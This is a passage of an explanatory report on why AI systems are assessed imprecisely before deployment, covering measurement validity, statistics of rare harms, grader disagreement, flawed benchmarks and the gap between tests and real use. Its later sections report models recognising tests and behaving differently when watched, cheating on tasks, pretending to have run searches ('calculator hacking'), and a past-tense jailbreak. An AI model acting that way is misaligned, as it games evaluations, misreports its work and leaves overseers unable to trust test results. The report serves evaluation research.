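# Why AI systems are assessed imprecisely before deployment, and what harm-based governance frameworks do about it

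## What does an assessment before deployment set out to establish?

Pre-deployment assessment uses tests, audits and written analyses to judge how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system will perform and what damage it may do, before the system is put to use. Developers do much of this work, and buyers, regulators and outside researchers do some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on such tests when they decide whether to release a model, and describes the tests as very uneven in quality.

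Harm-based governance frameworks are one attempt to make these judgments more precise. They start from a list of harms, such as physical injury or the wrongful refusal of credit. For each harm, they specify what evidence to collect, who is responsible and what should happen after a bad result.

### Models, systems and deployment

A model is a computer program that takes an input and produces a prediction, a classification or new content. Most current models learn to do this from data. A system, which is what people deal with, combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window.

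When a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, the system includes the old loan records from which the model learned, the model, the application form, and the screen on which a loan officer reads the score. A wider definition also includes the officer and the bank's rules about when an officer may overrule the score. System safety, a branch of engineering, uses the wider definition. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety depends on how technical, human and organisational parts interact, so harm can occur even when each part works as intended. For instance, the model might rank applicants correctly, and a careful officer might still mistake a score of 60 for a 60% chance of repayment.

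Development means gathering data, training the model and building a product around it, and deployment means putting the system into real use. Different organisations often handle the two, and the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between them. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system (or has someone develop it) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A software firm that sells the loan model is a provider, and the bank is a deployer. The firm can test the model thoroughly and still know little about the bank's customers. This is one reason for the evaluation gap, which is the failure of test results to predict what happens in use.

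### Who assesses, and what they produce

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and, usually, a score. Researchers write benchmarks, and developers run them and often publish the scores in a "model card" or "system card", a document that also describes how they trained the model. For the loan model, a benchmark might consist of 10,000 past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows. Every model gets the same tasks, so results are easy to compare, but evaluators cannot use a fixed test to follow up on anything odd.

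A red team is a group of people, sometimes with automated help, who search for ways to make a system misbehave. They may be the developer's staff or outsiders, and they produce a list of failures with the inputs that caused them. A red-teamer might discover, for example, that changing only an applicant's postcode reverses the loan decision. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such a list, because it has no denominator. A short list is also weak evidence that the system has few faults. Bengio and colleagues point out that bugs frequently escape red teams, particularly teams with limited access or resources.

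An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may affect and how. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain deployers: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring and some kinds of insurance. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes this duty to developers, which does not match the legal text. Before first use, the bank would have to describe how it will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and its plans if those risks materialise. It would then have to notify a public authority of the results.

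Conformity assessment is the narrower process of demonstrating that a system on the Act's high-risk list meets the Act's requirements for such systems. It lets the provider put the CE mark on the product. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, outside examiners, which the law calls notified bodies, help assess some biometric systems and some regulated products. For the other stand-alone uses on the list, such as credit scoring, the provider checks its own system. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

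Finally, an audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard, policy or procedure. Internal staff or an independent third party can do it, before or after deployment. An auditor may check whether the bank kept the records its own policy requires without ever running the loan model.

The two European duties do not bind anyone yet. An amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. The delay was partly meant to let companies have the technical standards before the requirements apply.

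### From a component to a harm

Harm is damage that people, groups, institutions or the environment suffer because of a system's use. Risk is the possibility of harm, described by how likely and how severe the harm is. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whether the damage has occurred. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits case, in which a risk prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as fraudsters. The money those families lost was a harm, and the possibility of that loss was a risk before the system went live.

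Severity is how bad a harm is, including how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, counted in miles, patients, conversations or loan applications. A count of harms means little without exposure, because a system that wrongly refuses five of 50 applications is very different from one that wrongly refuses five of 50,000.

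A hazard is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm but is not yet harm. Bengio and colleagues instead apply the word to any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm. For testing, the engineers' definition of a hazard as a condition seems the most useful, because a tester can look for a condition before anything has happened.

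Rismani and colleagues link these terms in a chain, which they use to sort 791 published measures of AI ethics. The chain runs from a system component to an attribute, a measure, a criterion, a hazard and finally a harm. The chain for the bank's case is as follows.

The component under test is the model's output, its yes or no to each applicant. The attribute, an observable property of that component, is how approvals are distributed among groups of applicants. To measure it, the tester divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the advantaged group's. If the model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

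The tester compares that number with a criterion, or threshold, the value at which a decision changes. A common rule of thumb is that the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Since 0.70 falls short, the tester reports a hazard: people in group B systematically get fewer loans. The harm occurs later and elsewhere, when the bank turns down a woman who would have repaid and she cannot buy the van she needs for her business.

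The ratio of approval rates is a less reliable indicator of harm than it seems. A ratio of 0.70 might partly reflect real differences in income or debt between the two groups. A model with a ratio of exactly 1.00 can still do considerable harm if it approves equal shares of both groups but, in group B, refuses people who would repay and lends to those who will default.

So the ratio may not measure fairness very well. Fairness is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a test has to approach through something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl formalised it, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recounts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the evidence that bears on it, and each item is a question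 one can put to the loan ratio:

- Does the test cover the whole construct or only the part that is easy to measure? The ratio covers approvals and leaves out interest rates and loan sizes.
- Do the scores agree with some outside criterion? One could check whether banks with low ratios also lose more discrimination cases.
- Do the scores move with related measures and stay independent of unrelated ones? The ratio ought to track the gap in wrongful refusals, and it ought not to track the size of the bank.

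*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reproduces a longer list from the researchers Jacobs and Wallach, which includes the consequences of using the measurement. These consequences matter because people can change their behavior to improve a measured result. For example, a bank that knows a regulator is watching its approval ratio can raise the ratio by making very small loans.

People also disagree about what fair lending is. Some define it as equal approval rates, and others as equal treatment of people who are equally likely to repay. Better statistics will not settle this disagreement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI researchers should borrow from the social sciences, partly so that people with other kinds of expertise can help debate the concepts before anyone builds a test.

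Reliability, a separate property, is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The repetition may be a second run of the same test or a second person grading the same answers. The loan ratio is very reliable in this sense, because anyone who recomputes it from the same file gets 0.70 again, but it can still be a poor measure of fairness.

### What "precise" can mean

People who call an assessment imprecise may be complaining about any of three things, and the remedies are different.

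An assessment needs, among other things, a specific claim to test. "The model may be biased" is so vague that no finding could contradict it. "The model will wrongly refuse self-employed applicants in group B more often than similar applicants in group A" is specific about what could go wrong and for whom, so a test could show it to be false.

An assessment can also set out to establish frequency. A precise answer gives a rate, the exposure behind it and a margin of error. Suppose the tester got the ratio of 0.70 from n applicants in each group. The usual approximation uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is √[(1 − 0.60)/(0.60n) + (1 − 0.42)/(0.42n)]. With 100 applicants per group, this gives a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.93. That range includes the threshold of 0.80, so the test has not established whether the model's ratio is above or below it. With 1,000 applicants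 per group, the interval shrinks to about 0.64 to 0.76, which is entirely below the threshold. This margin covers only chance variation in sampling applicants, not the error from using a ratio that measures the wrong thing.

The last is the decision. An assessment is precise in this sense if someone has decided, preferably in advance, which result would change what happens next. The bank might write down that it will delay the launch if the whole interval lies below 0.80. Some AI companies make "if-then commitments" of this form. For example, if a model gives novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, the company will add security measures and restrict how people can use it.

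An assessment can easily have one of these and lack the rest. The bank's fundamental rights impact assessment might name recent immigrants as a group at risk and explain that their short credit histories may lead the model to refuse people who would repay. That is a definite claim, but Article 27 does not require an estimate of how often this will happen. The only frequency it requires is how often the bank intends to use the system, which measures exposure. It also does not require a finding that would stop the launch, since the measures it lists apply once a risk has materialised. The bank could conscientiously complete every item, notify the authority and go live without knowing whether it will wrongly refuse ten people a year or ten thousand.

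### Starting from principles, from risk tiers or from harms

Governance frameworks differ in their starting point. Under a principle-based framework, assessors start with values such as fairness, transparency and privacy and look for evidence that a system respects them. The bank would ask whether its model is fair, and would then have to decide what that means. A risk-based framework sorts systems into tiers by presumed danger and sets duties for each tier. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so the bank has the same duties whether its model is good or bad. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes Australia, Canada and the United States taking steps towards the same approach, and objects that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. A harm-based framework starts with what people could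 lose. The bank would list wrongful refusals and worse loan terms, then decide what evidence and thresholds each one requires.

Some criticism of the tiers also applies to frameworks that start from harms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticizes risk-based regulation for assuming that regulators can identify and list harms through essentially linear reasoning. A framework built on a list of harms depends on that assumption at least as much.

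In practice, frameworks mix these types. The AI Act sorts systems into risk tiers, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and protects fundamental rights, which are closer to principles. Its impact assessment, which applies only to systems in the high-risk tier, requires the bank to name specific harms to specific groups. *AI Harmonics* describes itself as a risk assessment framework but starts from records of harm that has already occurred.

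## How much error is in the tests themselves?

### Sampling error

A test covers only a sample of what people might ask a system to do, and a different sample would have given a slightly different result. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts and 20 of the answers are harmful. The measured rate, p, is 2%. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is √[p(1 − p)/n], where n is the number of prompts. In this example, it is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 1.1% to 2.9%.

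The developer would need four times as many prompts to halve that interval. Comparing two chatbots is harder. If a second one gives harmful answers to 3% of 1,000 other prompts, the one-point difference has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +2.4 points, so the developer still does not know which chatbot is safer.

The formula also requires the prompts to be independent. Test writers break this condition when they ask several questions about the same passage or reword one question many times. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 scenarios with ten wordings each, and the chatbot treats all ten alike. The test then contains only as much information as 100 prompts, so the interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%.

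Even with independent prompts, the usual interval is an approximation, and it works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Many current tests are smaller. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, such as the Wilson score interval. For 20 harmful answers in 1,000, it gives 1.3% to 3.1%, which is close to the usual interval. But if the test finds no harmful answers, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the developer had proved that the harm never happens.

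The error in a score also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It explains that the interval for the wider population is larger because it includes the chance involved in which questions the benchmark's writers chose. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not in the wider population. The wider population is nearly always the one that matters for judging harm, because a deployed chatbot will be asked questions that weren't in the benchmark.

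### Harms too rare to show up

Rare harms need a different calculation. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance that one trial produces no harmful answer is 1 − p, and the chance that all n trials produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give this result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

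So after 10,000 trials without a harmful result, the true rate may still be 0.03%. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. If each user had one conversation a week like those in the test, a rate of 0.03% would mean 360,000 harmful conversations a week.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Weekly cases at that rate, with 1.2 billion conversations |
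|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,600 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero, but they rest on optimistic assumptions. The trials must be a random sample of real conversations, which a developer can only guess at before release, the model must not change afterwards, and the grader must catch every harmful answer. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the upper bound after 10,000 clean trials becomes 720,000 cases a week. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car must cover to show that it is safe.

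Statisticians can replace the approximation with the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, but this adds no information to the test results. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the interval's lower bound is often zero, because a test has to be extremely large to show that a rare behaviour has a rate above zero. When a test of ordinary size finds no instance of a harm, the developer therefore cannot tell whether the harm never occurs or occurs thousands of times a week.

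*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did so once. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate to volumes they have not tested. Their forecasts held for behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. At that ratio, a test of 10,000 queries could support forecasts for up to 10 million, but 1.2 billion is 120 times that number.

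### Graders who disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. Suppose two graders, either people or AI models, read the same 1,000 answers. Each flags 20 as harmful, but only five of those answers are the same. They agree on 970 answers, or 97%, but two graders who each flagged 2% of the answers at random would agree about 96% of the time.

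Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23, which is poor. The harm rate is 0.5% if both graders must flag an answer and 3.5% if one is enough. That range is wider than the sampling interval, and sending more prompts would not narrow it.

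Evaluators often don't report this error. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure. The author chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the fraction does not describe the whole field. He proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of graders: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or legal compliance.

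Many tests of agents also use an AI model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an experiment in which swapping one simulated customer for another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The paper treats the losses from different parts of a test as multiplying. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulated customers 80% and the graders 75%, at most 42% is left. This seems most useful as a warning that a test can be bad even when each part is fairly good. The paper offers the calculation as a heuristic, not a theorem, and its author could not put a number on the graders' share for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined.

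Developers increasingly use AI models to grade test answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance on this practice in 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation pushes evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about.

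### Tests that measure something else

That warning concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named for. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in tests of language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

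The reviewers then recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions:

- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations.
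- 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The choice of questions can distort a score without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how well it will handle large numbers.

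The review also has some measurement error. A second reviewer read 46 randomly chosen articles, and the average agreement was 0.524 on a kappa scale, so the percentages for matters of judgement are rough. The count of articles with statistical tests is probably firmer, since a reader can simply look for them. The review excludes tests that companies run but don't publish at conferences. An article that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, but the review does establish that readers of these benchmarks usually lack the information to judge whether the tests are valid.

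### A careful benchmark that wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a good case to study because its makers took much more care than most. It has 500 programming tasks drawn from reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and must change the code, which hidden software tests then check. OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound. The scores mattered for safety as well as marketing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without human help was a key component of one of the risk levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

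The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description. For example, one task required a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name.

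The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that its model tended to fail. But the audited tasks alone include about 82 faulty ones, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for the benchmark to tell good models apart.

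OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The likely explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included test questions or their answers. The 500 tasks come from public code, which developers use to train models. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

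Faulty tests that reject correct work make models look weaker than they are, and contamination makes them look stronger. Models also look stronger when tests pass work that a project's maintainers would reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 tasks. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that many changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the maintainers to accept. Nobody can simply subtract these errors from a score, because some raise it, others lower it, and they differ from model to model.

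OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The two groups of checkers again did not fully agree, with an AI-assisted review counting 200 broken tasks and a panel of engineers counting 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect skill, but some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes.

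### Harms that no question covers

A benchmark can have sound questions, good graders and a narrow confidence interval, and still contain nothing about the harm a regulator is worried about. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for the European Union's AI Act. The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should consider when assessing the most serious risks. The study used an AI model to label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the listed capabilities and tendencies that each question tested.

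They found no questions at all on three capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. Five questions concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned cyberattacks. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions bore on the tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% on unreliable performance. (One question can have several labels.)

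Even the items that seem well covered are covered less well than they appear. Most of the questions under false statements come from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, and are included only because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Most of the 813 questions on conflict with human values test whether a model knows the ethical theories in a philosophy exam. A model could answer all of these correctly and still act against its users' wishes.

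*Measurement Without Validity* overstates the finding by applying it to all public benchmarks, when Prandi and colleagues examined only six. They deliberately left out coding benchmarks, an obvious place to look for skills relevant to AI research, and did not cover the specialised, often confidential tests that companies commission from outside evaluators. The AI model's labels seem adequate for showing the broad pattern, since on a sample of 597 questions their agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But that sample probably contained few or no questions on the rarest capabilities and tendencies, so it is weak evidence that the model would have recognised such a question. The safest conclusion is that a developer who presents only scores from these famous benchmarks has offered almost no evidence about loss of control over AI systems.

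Specialised tests exist for that risk, but they also have problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored such studies on several kinds of validity and rated the plausibility of loss of control, on present evidence, as weak. The paper stresses that this rating reflects the immaturity of the tests and is not a finding that the risk is low. A decision-maker who takes it to mean that the risk is low makes the same mistake as the developer who sees zero failures and concludes that the failure rate is zero.

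### Repairs and their limits

The easiest fix is to report a confidence interval with each score. In a draft guide, NIST asks evaluators to report intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers, according to ExecutiveGov. Reporting intervals would help a great deal with sampling error, but not with other kinds of error. A developer could report an interval of only a few points on SWE-bench Verified while a sixth of its tasks were faulty, and readers might trust the score more because of the interval.

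Agreement figures are almost as easy to report, and they would expose cases like the two graders with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.23. But they measure consistency, and graders can be consistently wrong. Two AI graders trained on similar data may miss the same harmful answers, which would make a high kappa misleading.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that joins a score to a description of the benchmark, the settings of the run and the identity of whoever reported it. The record also flags missing settings and conflicting results. The team applied the format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of those results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported any results. Where several organisations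 had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

That last figure suggests that much of the error in published scores would go unnoticed without a second tester. A card can show that nobody has repeated a test, but someone else has to pay to repeat it. The card also can't recover settings the developer never wrote down, and even a complete card may describe a test that measures the wrong thing.

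In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) propose that evaluators address gaps in coverage by declaring what they will test before they begin. They break each broad requirement into criteria that a grader can answer with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". For a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak, "do not increase transmission risk" becomes several criteria, including a rule that the chatbot must ask about vaccination status if it does not know it. Experts give more weight to criteria whose failure would do more damage, and the evaluator reports what share of the weighted list the test covered. This makes claims about coverage much more specific, but the share does not account for harms that the experts failed to list.

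Contamination has the most direct remedy, which is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*). But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, and it doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is taking a test, even if the model has never seen the questions.

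## Why do systems behave differently in use than in tests?

A developer could fix every fault in its tests and still misjudge what will happen after release. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and attribute it to three limitations of current testing. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Second, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Medical models with strong scores, for example, have given real users unsafe or ambiguous answers. Third, nobody can design tests that anticipate every way a system will fail. For example, a model trained to refuse a harmful request can comply when the same request is put in the past tense.

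Better benchmarks would remove the shortcuts, but they would help much less with problems that arise in real use and with unforeseen failures, because their causes are mostly outside the test.

### Different users ask different things

A harm rate is an average over the questions people ask. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of health questions and 0.1% of all others. If a tenth of the test prompts concern health, the measured rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.49%. A pharmacy then puts the same chatbot on its website, where 80% of the questions concern health, and the rate becomes 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 3.22%. A larger test with the same mix of prompts would only have measured the 0.49% more precisely.

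In safety tests, developers deliberately pick prompts that are likely to cause failures. This helps them find faults, but it is a poor way to learn how common those faults are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. One used OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. The other took recent conversations with the old model and had the new model write the next reply. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, which is close to chance, and the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time.

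Replaying did less well at estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. It is also more accurate with private conversations, which only the developer has. Outsiders can use public chats instead, but with chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### People over-trust what they read

Most tests grade a system's output, but in many products a person reads that output and then decides. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If recruiters catch nine in ten of those mistakes, the company loses 1% of its good applicants. After six months of mostly sound advice, the recruiters may check less carefully and catch only three in ten, which raises the loss to 7%. A test of the tool alone would give the same result in both cases.

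*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a subtler version. A tool that ranks job applicants influences recruiters through both its scores and the order in which it lists the applicants. Recruiters who are short of time tend to start at the top and may never reach the bottom. A scoring error that looks small in a test, such as one that moves an applicant from 10th place to 40th, can have the same effect as a rejection.

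### Tools, instructions and updates arrive later

A company that buys access to a model usually adds its own instructions, connects the model to its files, and sometimes trains it further. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable models. A company that reran the benchmarks after such a change would therefore have missed the problem.

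The software around a model can matter just as much. Williams and colleagues studied "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attributed most of this error to differences between their test software and the software that served real users. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

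Rates of misbehaviour also change after a model is released. Williams and colleagues found that, for many types of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during that time, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users.

### The system changes the people it affects

Once applicants learn that a hiring tool rewards certain phrases, they put those phrases in their CVs, and the scores no longer measure what they measured in the test. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so if it retrains the model on its own records, those records won't correct its mistakes about them. A test on old records shows neither effect, because the people in those records had not yet encountered the system.

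This kind of feedback may be minor within a single chat. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation, and in preliminary experiments, simulating several did not noticeably improve their estimates. But those experiments don't show how much feedback matters over the months in which recruiters and applicants get used to a tool.

### One model ends up in many products

A small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a fault in one model can appear in every product that depends on it. The harm it does depends on the product. A model that occasionally invents a drug dose is dangerous in an app for nurses but harmless in one for novelists. Developers often don't know which products use their models.

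*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, recommends that a model's developer and the companies that deploy it run different tests. This makes sense, since the nursing company knows its nurses. But Holmes and colleagues point out that many organisations adopting AI have no evaluation staff and rely on whatever tools are available, which rarely measure what matters most to them.

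### Some models recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real use, and some act differently as a result. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9–100% of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. A model that can make this distinction when asked may not make it unprompted. In OpenAI's tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning in roughly 1% to 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

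Other measurements suggest that recognition of tests is becoming more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in its developer's safety tests as in ordinary use, except in one test.

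Recognising a test affects an assessment if it changes how the model behaves, and the direction of the change matters. The usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being watched, which makes test results too reassuring. Hobbhahn describes supporting evidence, in which suppressing a model's awareness of the test led to more covert harmful behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when told it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

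In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This might explain part of the disagreement with peralice, whose added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may do worse in a test because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

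A regulator cannot correct a test result by adding a safety margin, because the error may go either way. It would be most useful to know how much each model's behaviour changes between tests and use, and in which direction, but developers do not always publish this. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

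More realistic tests would help only up to a point. Evaluators often want to know how a model would act in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI, and a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given such work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the results can still be valid, because if the same task would look just as suspicious in real use, the model should behave the same way in both. That seems right as long as such tasks stay rare. Once companies assign them routinely, they will stop looking suspicious in use, and older test results may no longer apply.

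### Describing the setting before choosing a measure

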